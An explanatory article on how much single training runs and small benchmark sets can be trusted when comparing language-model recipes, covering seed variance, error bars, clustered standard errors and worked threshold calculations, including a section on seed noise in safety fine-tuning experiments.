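# Statistical reliability of single-run ablations and small language-model evaluations

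## What a quick comparison is and what can move its result

An ablation is an experiment that changes one part of a language model's training, or of a system built around the model, and compares the result with an unchanged version. The change might be to a source of training text, a detail of the model's architecture, or the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model's weights (its internal numbers). Developers usually compare the two versions with an evaluation, or eval, which is a set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. HumanEval, a widely used programming eval, has 164 problems. For each one, the model writes a short Python function from a description, and automatic tests check whether the function works. The score is the share of problems the model solves.

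Developers run ablations because intuition is a poor guide to what helps a model. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), from Hugging Face, a company that hosts and trains open models, reports that training on scientific papers can make a small model worse, even though they look like excellent training text. The company ran more than 100 ablations while building a model with 3 billion weights. Its standard ablation trained a 1-billion-weight model for about a day and a half on eight graphics processors (GPUs). The team changed one thing at a time and added each change that helped to the baseline for the next test. Ablations and debugging together took 161,280 GPU hours, compared with 276,480 for the main training run. With so much computing time already needed, training every variant several times seems hard to justify.

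Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the same practice at a much larger scale. Beam has 501 billion weights, and the company used proxy runs, which are small training runs that stand in for a large one, to choose the data for a late stage of its training. Each proxy run drew half its data from a mixture the company had already used at full scale and half from the new source being tested.

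Suppose a developer uses training recipe A and is deciding whether to switch to recipe B, which differs in one source of data. The developer trains one model on each recipe and runs HumanEval once on each model. A's model solves 82 of the 164 problems (50%), and B's solves 87 (53%).

### What "B is better" would require

Whether B's model is better depends on what "better" means. It solved five more of these problems in this run, and establishing that takes no statistics. It is less certain that it would score higher again if both models were retested on the same problems, and less certain still that it would score higher on 164 other problems of the same kind. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by NIST, the US standards agency, in February 2026, distinguishes between these last two claims. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the set,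 and generalized accuracy is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Even generalized accuracy is too narrow a measure for choosing a recipe, because the developer will probably discard both of these models and train a bigger one. The developer needs to know whether models trained on recipe B tend to beat models trained on recipe A, and one model from each is weak evidence for that. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) state in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* that before concluding that B is the better dataset or setting, one would want a gain larger than the differences among models trained on A with different seeds. A seed is the number that starts a random process, such as the choice of a model's initial weights.

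### What could have differed with the recipes unchanged

At least seven things besides the recipe could have produced a gap of five problems. Rerunning the eval on the same two models reveals only some of them.

| What could have differed | For example | Does rerunning the eval reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training seed | Other initial weights, or the same data in another order | No |
| Final checkpoint | Training stops a few hundred steps earlier | No |
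| Choice of questions | Another 164 problems of the same kind | No |
| Sampled answers | The model writes a different function on its second attempt | Yes |
| Serving hardware | Other GPUs, or a tighter memory limit | Only if the hardware or its load changes between runs |
| Prompt | Other wording of the same instructions | No |
| Grader | Stricter tests, or another AI model as judge | Only the grader's inconsistency, not its leanings |

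The first two rows concern training. Madaan and colleagues trained ten models that were identical except for the seed of their initial weights, and their scores differed. Scores also vary between checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, warns that over a small number of training steps this variation can exceed the real change. Reflection AI makes its training deterministic, so that the same inputs give the same model, which helps its engineers trace faults. But repeating a deterministic run doesn't show what another seed would have produced.

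A setting common to both runs can also affect the result. According to *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025), slight adjustments to the learning rate can make the findings of small-scale data ablations inconsistent. B might win at the learning rate the developer happened to pick and lose at a slightly different one.

A language model's answers vary between runs because it normally picks each word, or piece of a word, at random, with more probable words picked more often. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), collected 60,000 attempts by AI agents at SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repair tasks. A single run's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they selected. Scores still varied at temperature 0, the setting meant to make a model always pick its most probable word.

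Some of this remaining variation comes from how GPUs round numbers, which depends on how they divide up the work. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the number of requests in a batch can all affect a model's outputs even at this setting, though higher numerical precision largely fixes the problem. Agents that install software and run programs are also affected by the computing resources available to them. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026), engineers varied only these resources and kept the model, the surrounding software and the tasks fixed. The score was 6 points higher with no resource limits than with the strictest ones. The engineers also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, but did not measure this formally.

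A rerun captures variation in sampled answers, which a careful developer reports separately from training variation. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), for example, tested finished models on the same 30 competition mathematics problems under three sampling seeds and concluded that gaps of a point or less on that set were noise. It reported the spread among three independent training runs separately.

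Prompts and graders differ from the other sources of variation because somebody chose them. How much the prompt matters depends heavily on what is measured. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 36% of the variance in the originality of outputs to the prompt and 11% to repeated sampling. For fluency, the prompt accounts for only 4% and sampling for 34%. These percentages shouldn't be applied to Python problems, but they show that the prompt's effect can't be assumed to be small.

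HumanEval grades answers with mechanical tests, but many other evals use a second language model as judge, so the judge's instructions can also affect the result. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two judge models with two equivalent sets of instructions. One judge preferred the same answer under both wordings on 8 of 10 questions, the other on 7 of 10, though ten questions are too few to estimate these rates precisely. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) reports a case closer to the comparison of A and B, in which bringing in another judge reversed the order of two models in one of two settings.

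### Putting numbers on the spread

In Recipe A's result, each problem scores 1 if the model solved it and 0 if not. There are 82 of each, so the average score is 0.5. The variance is the average squared distance from that average. Every score is 0.5 away, so the variance is 0.5² = 0.25. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, 0.5, and describes how far a single problem's score typically is from the average.

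The developer cares about the average itself, and averages over many problems move much less than single scores do. The standard error is the estimated standard deviation of the average. For problems drawn independently it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of their number:

0.5 / √164 = 0.039, or 3.9 percentage points.

A 95% confidence interval runs 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score, here from about 42% to 58%. Over many repetitions, 95% of intervals built this way would contain the true value. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this calculation for ordinary question-and-answer evals. The calculation treats the 164 problems as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population.

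B's 53% is well inside A's interval. That is a reason for caution, but it does not settle the comparison, because the difference between two scores has its own standard error, which depends on whether the two models fail on the same problems. The difference is statistically significant at the 5% level if, with no true difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large less than 5% of the time. Significance does not indicate whether a gap is large enough to matter. Power is the probability that an experiment detects a real effect of a given size. An eval with 80% power to detect a ten-point gain will miss such a gain one time in five, and a three-point gain far more often.

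Miller and Wang both split the variance of a single model's scores into two parts, using a standard result called the law of total variance:

total variance = question variance + generation variance.

Question variance arises because the model is more likely to solve some problems than others. Generation variance is the variation among repeated answers to the same problem, averaged over the problems. Three hypothetical models that all score 50% show why the distinction matters.

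Suppose three models each solve half of the problems on average. The first always solves the same half and always fails the rest, so all of its variance, 0.25, is question variance. The second has an even chance on every problem, so all of its 0.25 is generation variance. The third, taken from an example of Miller's, has chances of success spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the problems. Its question variance is 1/12 and its generation variance is 1/6, which add up to 0.25. On a fresh set of 164 problems, each model's count of correct answers would have a standard deviation of about 6. On a rerun of the same set, the standard deviation would be 0 for the first model, about 6 for the second and about 5 for the third.

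A developer who reruns the eval on the first model and gets 82 every time has shown only that the generation part of the noise is zero, not that the score is exact. Wang finds the same problem with training curves, which plot scores at successive checkpoints. If B's curve stays above A's throughout, this isn't repeated confirmation that B is better, because every checkpoint is scored on the same questions. Wang accepts such curves as evidence only where generation accounts for by far the larger part of the noise.

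The law as written describes one finished model with one prompt and one grader. The training seed adds further variation, which the 3.9 points above do not include.

### Errors that no error bar covers

The calculation so far covers only random error, which shrinks as the developer averages over more problems or attempts. Bias pushes scores in one direction and does not shrink with averaging. According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), averaging within one design reduces the error from questions, prompt wordings and repetitions, but not the effect of a fixed choice such as the scoring method. With an over-strict grader, averaging ten thousand runs would give a precise score that is still too low.

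In February 2026, OpenAI stopped relying on the software eval SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gave contamination as a reason. An eval is contaminated when its problems or answers appear in training data. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited SWE-Bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Some tests rejected correct solutions for lacking details that the task never mentioned, and others checked so little that incomplete solutions passed. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

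By then the best models had reached 80.3% on the 731 public tasks. The formula above gives that score a 95% interval of roughly plus or minus 3 points, which accounts for sampling error but not for the broken tasks.

A bias that affects A and B equally may largely cancel when the developer subtracts one score from the other, but contamination often does not cancel. Suppose B's extra data source contains near-copies of some HumanEval problems. B would then beat A under every seed and on every rerun, but this would not be evidence that recipe B produces models that are better at programming. This is a failure of validity, because the eval measures something other than what the developer wants to know. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, addresses validity in its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*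 (2026). The guidance separates construct validity (whether an eval measures the concept it is supposed to measure) from external validity (whether results under test conditions carry over to real ones).

An evaluation can lack validity even when nothing is wrong with its questions. Hugging Face points out that models predict Wikipedia text more easily than ordinary web pages, so training on Wikipedia lowers prediction error without necessarily making the model more capable. In Anthropic's experiment, generous memory limits let agents succeed with heavyweight methods that tight limits would have stopped, so the two setups were in effect different tests.

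### Private choices and public claims

How much of this a developer must rule out depends on who will rely on the result. Choosing recipe B for next week's experiments is a private decision. If the two recipes are equally good, the choice does no harm, and if B is slightly worse, a later ablation may expose the mistake. A developer who makes a hundred such choices can make progress overall even if many of them are wrong. The main danger is that a recipe that won by chance becomes the new baseline and distorts later tests.

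Once a claim such as "recipe B improves coding" or "removing this data did no harm" is published, other people will act on it, and most of them cannot retrain the models to check it. OpenAI, for example, uses eval results in deployment decisions under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. Anthropic's engineers advise scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points on agentic evals until the setups are documented and matched, and the gap between A and B is almost exactly 3 points. Outsiders also cannot tell from a published score of 53% whether the developer trained one model on recipe B or trained five and reported the best.

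## Measuring how much training runs differ by seed alone

A developer can measure training-seed variation by training recipe A several more times, changing only the seed, and scoring every copy on the same eval. The standard deviation of those scores shows how much results vary by seed alone, and the developer compares the effect found in each later ablation with it. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, advise doing this before any ablations. They did it only after building five extra training datasets, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

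Suppose recipes A and B are equally good, and that scores from both scatter around the same average with standard deviation s. The developer trains one model on each. The variances of independent quantities add, so the gap between the two scores has variance s² + s² = 2s² and standard deviation √2 × s. If the scores follow a normal distribution, 95% of the gaps that chance produces will be smaller than

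1.96 × √2 × s ≈ 2.77 × s.

This is the threshold for two single runs. A developer who forgets the √2 and compares the gap with 1.96 × s will mistake chance for a real difference about 17% of the time instead of 5%. The formula assumes that s is known exactly and that B's runs vary as much as A's. Either assumption may be wrong, and researchers also dispute whether seed spread is the right measure for every comparison, but the threshold is a quick first check.

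### Ten copies of one model

Madaan and colleagues made the foundational measurement for language models of a practical size by training ten models from different initial weights. Each model had 7 billion weights and was trained on the same 210 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the same order. The team scored the models on 13 benchmarks. The table applies the threshold to the spread in the ten finished models' scores on six of them.

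| Eval | Questions | Average score (%) | Seed standard deviation (points) | Threshold for two single runs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (finishing a passage) | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.12 | 0.3 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 1,838 | 76.9 | 0.39 | 1.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,319 | 4.1 | 0.52 | 1.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1,165 | 39.7 | 0.87 | 2.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 11.9 | 1.75 | 4.9 |
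| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.8 | 2.04 | 5.7 |

A one-point gain on HellaSwag is three times the threshold, but on COPA it is a single question and provides almost no evidence of improvement. On HumanEval, 4.9 points is about eight problems, so two runs of the same recipe could differ by as much as recipe B's five-problem lead. The 4.9-point figure applies only roughly to the developer's models, because they solve about half of the problems and Madaan's solved 12%. But Madaan and colleagues found that the spread stayed fairly constant as scores rose during training.

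Small evals have larger seed spreads partly because models trained with different seeds fail on different questions. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of small models that differed only by seed. Accuracy was mostly consistent, but agreement on individual answers was only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of these disagreements cancel out over thousands of questions, but often not over a hundred. When Madaan and colleagues cut HellaSwag to 100 selected questions, the seed standard deviation, averaged over training, rose from 0.21 to 2.06 points. *SD-Search* (2026), which trained models to answer questions with a search engine, reports a similar pattern over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.6 to 1.0 points on test sets of more than 3,000 questions and 2.2 to 2.8 points on a set of 125. Adding questions can therefore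 remove some of the measured seed spread without any more training.

Madaan and colleagues describe seed variation as generally well below the 95% confidence interval that comes from having a limited number of questions. But this compares one standard deviation with almost two standard errors. Dividing their intervals by 1.96 gives the standard error, which is a fairer comparison. On HumanEval, the standard error is 2.0 points and the seed standard deviation is 1.1 (both averaged over training). On five of the 13 benchmarks, the seed standard deviation is larger than the standard error.

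### Steadier ways to score the same models

The same questions can give a steady or an erratic score depending on the format. MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, has 14,042 multiple-choice questions. In its standard format, the prompt lists the possible answers, labeled A to D, and the scorer takes the letter to which the model assigns the highest probability. In the cloze format, the prompt omits the list, and the scorer takes the answer text with the highest probability.

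Madaan's models averaged 25.9% in the standard format, where guessing gives 25%, and 37.5% in the cloze format. The standard format also requires a model to connect each answer to its letter, which these models had probably not learned to do yet. A larger model that the team trained for longer supports this explanation, since its standard score jumped at around 800 billion tokens and was higher than its cloze score from then on.

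Before that jump, the standard format mostly measures noise. Its seed standard deviation was 0.49 points, against 0.12 for cloze, and its score hardly rose with training. The rank correlation between score and training time was 0.09 for the standard format and 0.95 for cloze. Madaan and colleagues therefore recommend the cloze format for pretraining ablations. Cloze still seems to predict later results, since scores in the two formats had a correlation of 0.92 across 70 finished models.

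Another remedy is to replace right-or-wrong scoring with a continuous metric, such as the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. If a different seed moves that probability from 0.49 to 0.51, the model may switch from a wrong answer to a right one. The question's score then rises from 0 to 1 under right-or-wrong scoring, but by only 0.02 under the continuous metric. On HumanEval, the standard deviation across seeds was 15% of the average score with right-or-wrong scoring and under 1% with a continuous metric.

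A metric that varies little between seeds may also vary little between recipes, so low seed variance alone is not enough to make it useful. On GSM8K, the continuous metric varied less across seeds than accuracy did, but it tracked training progress less closely, with a rank correlation of 0.30 against 0.74 for accuracy.

### What a new seed changes

A training run uses random numbers for several purposes, and a developer has to know which of them the seed controls. Unlike Madaan's team, Van der Wal and colleagues varied both the initial weights and the data order. They did ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. They also list some earlier collections of repeated runs, including 25 of BERT, an older model that processes text but does not generate it, and ten of GPT-2 in two sizes.

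Most of the fifty runs in PolyPythias trained stably, but two of the ten largest models had spikes in training error and ended with accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Outliers like these are a problem for the threshold, which assumes a normal distribution. If one run in five fails this way, a developer who trains three copies of the baseline will see no failures about half the time, and will then set the threshold much too low.

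Changing the seed can also change less of a training run than the developer thinks. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) reports three-seed results for a model that handles images and text. Its seed setting changed the initial weights but didn't affect data shuffling, so all three runs read the training examples in the same order. The paper therefore describes its standard deviations as a lower bound. A developer can catch this problem by checking whether the first few batches of data differ between runs.

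### A cheaper estimate from a single run

Training most large models ten times is impractical, so Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, looked for a way to estimate seed variation without extra training. They trained ten 1-billion-parameter models with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. For each benchmark, they compared the spread of scores across these models with the spread across the last few checkpoints of a single run.

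Benchmarks whose scores varied more across a run's last checkpoints also varied more between seeds. R², the share of variation explained by a linear fit, was 0.82 for seeds that set the initial weights and 0.86 for seeds that set the data order. Heineman and colleagues therefore use the variation across the last checkpoints as their measure of noise, and combine it with the differences between models to calculate a signal-to-noise ratio. This variation can be large. ARC-Challenge scores spanned 1.7 points over the last 30 checkpoints of 1-billion-parameter models.

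This makes checkpoint spread a good way to find out which benchmarks are noisy, but putting it straight into the threshold formula is less safe. A high R² means that the two spreads rise and fall together across benchmarks, which could be true even if one were always twice the other. The two also measure different things, because Heineman and colleagues averaged each model's last checkpoints before calculating seed spread, which removes most of the variation between checkpoints. A developer who compares the final checkpoints of A and B faces both seed and checkpoint variation, so either spread alone may be too small. Averaging the last few checkpoints of each run removes some of the checkpoint variation with almost no extra compute, but leaves the effect of the seed.

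Some results need only one seed. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good outputs), accepts a single seed when measurements within the run show that seed variation must be small, as with an average over many prompts that also holds steady across settings. It rejects single-seed evidence for a two-point gain in accuracy and for any claim that a method is stable across runs.

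### Seed variation in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a much smaller dataset. Copies fine-tuned with different seeds do not always end up close together, even though they all start from the same model.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned large models to reason in Greek. They trained one configuration three times, varying only the seed, which set the initial values of the added weights and the order of the data. On a fixed set of 1,000 questions, with no randomness in the answers, the three models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, so two single runs would have to differ by more than about 12 points for the difference to be distinguished from seed variation. The differences the researchers had been interpreting were all smaller than the 7.7-point range of these three scores.

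They put training variation at roughly twice sampling variation, which they give as plus or minus 3.4 points. If that is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 1.7 points and the seed standard deviation is about two and a half times as large. But two of the scores are close together and the third is far below them, which looks more like an occasional failure than an even scatter. The low-scoring model also left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, against 10% and 3% for the others, so formatting may account for part of its lower score. The seed had a large effect on accuracy but very little on the behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to produce. All three models reasoned in Greek almost every time, and each model's typical reasoning length was between 132 and 152 words.

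Other fine-tuning experiments vary much less between seeds. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* found a standard deviation of 0.3 points over three training runs, about the same as the noise from rerunning the eval. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained programming models with reinforcement learning and found standard deviations of less than 0.5 points at 32 billion weights and about 0.7 to 1.0 at 7 billion. The three options it compared ranked in the same order under every seed. Reported standard deviations range from 0.3 to 4.4 points, so no general figure can replace a measurement on the developer's own setup.

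A confidence interval calculated from the test questions does not account for variation between seeds. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), an entry in an image-evaluation contest, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on four training sets of increasing size. With the original seed, errors fell by 14 out of 1,000 test items as the training set grew, and the 95% interval for the change at one of the size increases excluded zero. When averaged over three new seeds, the error counts for the four sizes differed by only one item.

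Scores for *ufakzeka-1* (2026), a Turkish model with 151 million weights, varied as much between seeds as across recipes. Its developer switched to three seeds per round and stopped interpreting one-point differences.

The spread between seeds on one test can also be a poor guide to the spread on another. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), six copies of a speech-recognition model trained with different seeds differed by 0.04 points in word error rate on speech like their training data. On Common Voice, a different collection of recordings, they differed by 8.57 points, and the copy that did best on the first test did worst on the second.

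The assumption that A and B have the same spread is also doubtful. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) found that seed variation in prediction error was up to three times larger at higher learning rates or with smaller batches. If B uses a higher learning rate than A, A's standard deviation may be far too small for the comparison. *PRIOR* (2026) tested two ways of preparing a model for reinforcement learning, with three seeds each, and found standard deviations of 0.19 and 1.08 points. This gap isn't clear evidence of a difference in stability, because with three normally distributed scores per recipe, chance would produce a ratio at least this lopsided about 6% of the time even if the true spreads were equal.

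### Seed variation in safety experiments

Safety experiments often fine-tune a model and count how many harmful requests it fulfils. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) tested how repeatable these counts are. They fine-tuned two small models on two ordinary instruction datasets with no safety-related questions, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset, and gave every model 440 unsafe requests.

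Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case, but the size of the effect depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, two models fine-tuned on the same data with the same settings fulfilled 73% and 82% of the requests. Some of this nine-point gap is generation noise, because the models sampled their answers at random. A higher sampling temperature made the models based on Llama more harmful on average, but the ranges overlapped so much that a researcher with one model at each setting could have concluded the opposite.

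*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports steadier results. Over three seeds, the attack success rate (the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer) had a standard deviation between 0.5 and 2.5 points. With a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the threshold for two single runs is still nearly 7 points.

Some safety metrics can vary more by seed than others, even in the same models. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) fine-tuned models to refuse some requests and answer others, and compared two seeds. The rate of unsafe answers differed by at most 2.3 points between seeds, but the rate of refusing harmless requests differed by as much as 8 points. The main effects of the training data were much larger than these differences. A developer would have a harder time checking whether a safety intervention makes a model too cautious than whether it reduces harm.

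A tiny eval makes these problems worse. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) trained one defence against harmful fine-tuning twice with identical settings. After the attack, one model refused 20% of harmful prompts and the other 40%, a difference of only two answers because the eval had ten prompts.

Seed variation also matters for research on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight models and thirteen training datasets under a single procedure, to separate the effects of training from differences in method between laboratories. The results could still vary by seed, and measuring that variation would require fine-tuning the same model on the same dataset several times with different seeds.

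### How far to trust three or five runs

A standard deviation estimated from only a few runs is imprecise. If scores are normally distributed, the chi-squared distribution gives a 95% confidence interval for the true value. For the three Greek runs, which had a measured standard deviation of 4.4 points, that interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points.

The threshold must rise to allow for this. Statisticians replace 1.96 with a larger number from Student's t distribution. The number depends on how many runs went into the estimate. The table gives the resulting thresholds as multiples of the measured standard deviation.

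| Baseline runs | 95% interval for the true standard deviation | Threshold for two further single runs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 to 6.3 times the measured value | 6.1 times |
| 5 | 0.6 to 2.9 times | 3.9 times |
| 10 | 0.7 to 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| Very many | Close to the measured value | 2.8 times |

Madaan's ten runs still leave some uncertainty about the standard deviation, and allowing for it raises the HumanEval threshold from 4.9 to 5.6 points. A developer who has already rerun the baseline can lower the threshold by comparing B's single run with the average of the baseline runs instead of with one of them. The threshold then falls to 5.0, 3.0 and 2.4 times the estimated standard deviation for three, five and ten baseline runs, so going from three runs to five brings a large improvement.

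### A case for single runs

Good research sometimes relies on single runs. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's web address before its text for the first 90% of training. Their 1.6-billion-weight model averaged 56.7% over ten tasks, against 55.7% for ordinary training, which needed 50% more data to reach the same score. Repeating every run would have taken a lot of compute, so the team trained each model once. To check the variation with less compute, they repeated only the last 10% of the ordinary model's training, three times on different data.

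The three averages were 55.7%, 55.5% and 55.6%, a standard deviation of 0.1 points. Even with the multiple of 6.1 for three runs, the threshold is 0.6 points, which the gain of 1.0 exceeds. Scores on individual tasks varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. The average varies less because ups and downs on the ten tasks partly cancel. If the tasks varied independently, their standard deviations would give the average a standard deviation of about 0.16, close to the 0.1 the team found.

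The check leaves out most of what a new seed would change, because all three models had the same initial weights and read the same data in the same order for the first 90% of training. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026), which also reran a late stage of training from one shared starting point, states that figures from such reruns do not measure seed variation over the full process. Gao and colleagues reran only the ordinary model, so the spread of the new method's results is unknown.

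How much this matters depends on the size of the missing variation. By the simple formula, a gain of 1.0 point would fall below the threshold only if the full seed standard deviation of the ten-task average exceeded 0.36 points, more than three times what the partial reruns showed. Madaan's complete reruns of a larger model are somewhat reassuring. Their standard deviations were 0.87 points on ARC-Challenge, 0.39 on PIQA and 0.51 on a test of social reasoning, compared with 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6 in the partial reruns.

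Other results in the same paper support the method better. Gao and colleagues trained separate pairs of models at four sizes and on three collections of web text, and the new method had the higher average every time. Some of the gains were small (0.2 points at 600 million weights and 0.6 at 3 billion), and neither would be convincing alone. But if the method made no difference, we would expect about half of the pairs to favour ordinary training, and none did.

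## Putting an error bar on one score from a small question set

The right error bar for recipe A's 50% on HumanEval depends on whether the score stands for benchmark accuracy (these 164 problems) or generalized accuracy (problems like these). For benchmark accuracy the problems are fixed and only the answers can change, so the error bar should contain generation variance alone. Generalized accuracy also depends on which problems got into the set, so its error bar needs question variance as well. If a model answers each of n questions K times, the standard errors are

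benchmark accuracy: √(generation variance / (n × K))

generalized accuracy: √((question variance + generation variance / K) / n).

Miller's model has evenly spread chances of success, giving a question variance of 1/12 and a generation variance of 1/6. With one answer to each of 164 problems, the standard error is 3.2 points for benchmark accuracy and 3.9 for generalized accuracy. With ten answers each, these errors fall to 1.0 and 2.5. More answers would shrink the benchmark error towards zero, but the generalized error can't go below 2.3 unless the developer adds problems.

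The gap between two models can therefore be statistically significant on a particular set of problems but not for problems of that kind in general. Suppose A and B answer every HumanEval problem ten times and average 50% and 53%, with their chances of success spread across problems roughly as in Miller's example. On these 164 problems, the gap has a standard error of 1.4 points, so a gap of 3 points is significant. For problems of this kind in general, the standard error is 3.5 points if the two models' chances of success are uncorrelated across problems, and 2.7 points if the correlation is 0.5. Either way, a 3-point gap could easily be chance, so the developer would know that B is better on HumanEval but not whether it is better at writing short Python functions in general.

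NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the agency's work on statistical models, shows the same contrast on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The usual standard-error formula gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy, but they are much wider than necessary for benchmark accuracy. NIST lets evaluators choose the measure as long as they state it. Benchmark accuracy suits a fixed exam that every version of a product must pass, but a developer choosing a training recipe needs at least generalized accuracy.

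That choice assumes the questions are a random draw from a larger population, which is never quite true, because people write or collect benchmark questions by hand. If they preferred puzzles with short solutions, the interval applies to a population of such puzzles.

### The basic formula

For right-or-wrong answers, with one answer per question, Miller's standard error for a score p on n questions is

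√(p × (1 − p) / n).

| Questions | Standard error at 50% (points) | 95% interval at 50% | Standard error at 90% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.1 | 32% to 68% | 5.5 |
| 164 | 3.9 | 42% to 58% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 47% to 53% | 0.9 |

Halving the error bar takes four times as many questions. If the eval gives partial credit, the analyst should use the measured standard deviation of the question scores divided by √n. Miller notes that Meta's Llama 3 report used the right-or-wrong formula even for partial-credit scores, which tends to make the intervals too wide.

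A more serious mistake is to count repeated answers as extra questions. Ten answers to each of 164 problems make 1,640 answers, and entering that number in the formula gives a standard error of 1.2 points. For the model in Miller's example, the correct figure for generalized accuracy is 2.5 points. The analyst should average the scores of the ten answers to each problem and treat each average as one score.

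### Questions that come in groups

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. DROP, a reading test, has many questions about each passage, and a model that misreads a passage will probably miss several of them. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which social scientists developed for grouped data. The analyst subtracts the average score from each question's score, adds up the differences within each group of related questions, squares each group's total and adds the squares. The clustered standard error is the square root of that sum divided by the number of questions.

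Suppose an eval has ten groups of ten questions, and a model gets five groups entirely right and five entirely wrong. After subtracting the mean score of 0.5 from each question's score, each group total is +5 or −5. The squared totals add up to 250, so the clustered standard error is √250 / 100 = 0.158, or 15.8 points. The ordinary formula gives 5.0 points if it counts 100 questions, but 15.8 if it counts the ten independent results this eval contains. If right and wrong answers were scattered at random within the groups, most of each total would cancel out and the clustered standard error would be close to the ordinary one.

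Miller measured the difference on three evals, using Anthropic's models.

| Eval | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error (points) | Clustered standard error (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions on passages) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM (school mathematics, translated) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H (questions on passages) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

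The number of questions needed rises with the square of the ratio of the clustered standard error to the unclustered one, so DROP's 9,622 questions measure a model about as precisely as 1,030 independent ones would. In MGSM, each group is one problem in several languages, and its 2,500 questions give about the same precision as 700 independent ones. RACE-H loses much less precision, even though it also has several questions per passage. An analyst has to calculate the size of the correction because it can't be guessed from the format of the eval.

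Small evals are more exposed to this problem because a developer may draw the questions from only a few sources. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this on GSM-Symbolic, which turns school mathematics questions into templates with changeable details. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems for one small model, keeping the mix of difficulty levels the same. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. The ordinary 95% interval was about equally wide in both cases, but it contained the model's score on the full pool 99% of the time with 100 templates and 51% with ten.

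Methods that account for groups of questions are also unreliable when there are few groups. Qiu tried a cluster bootstrap, which recalculates the score on many random resamples of whole groups. With ten templates, its 95% intervals covered the true score 85% of the time. SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 software tasks from 12 code repositories. On sets of 40 of these tasks, coverage was 91% with eight repositories, 53% with two and zero with one, which provides no information about how much repositories differ.

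That information has to come from elsewhere, such as earlier models' results on the same benchmark. Qiu uses those results to estimate ρ, the correlation between scores on questions from the same source, then multiplies the ordinary standard error by √(1 + (m − 1) × ρ), where m is the number of questions per source. For GSM-Symbolic, ρ was 0.74, so ten problems per template give a factor of 2.8. This raises the standard error from 3.4 to 9.4 points, close to the 9.2 that Qiu measured, and the wider intervals covered the true score at least 93% of the time. For the chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts, coverage with ten templates was only 76%.

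On SWE-bench Verified, ρ was only about 0.04, so the choice of repositories matters much less. Still, 40 tasks from two repositories gave a standard deviation of 9.0 points, compared with 7.1 for 40 tasks picked at random. Where ρ is high, the best use of a limited budget is one question from each of many sources, because at ρ = 0.74, going from five problems per template to ten lowers the standard deviation by about 2%.

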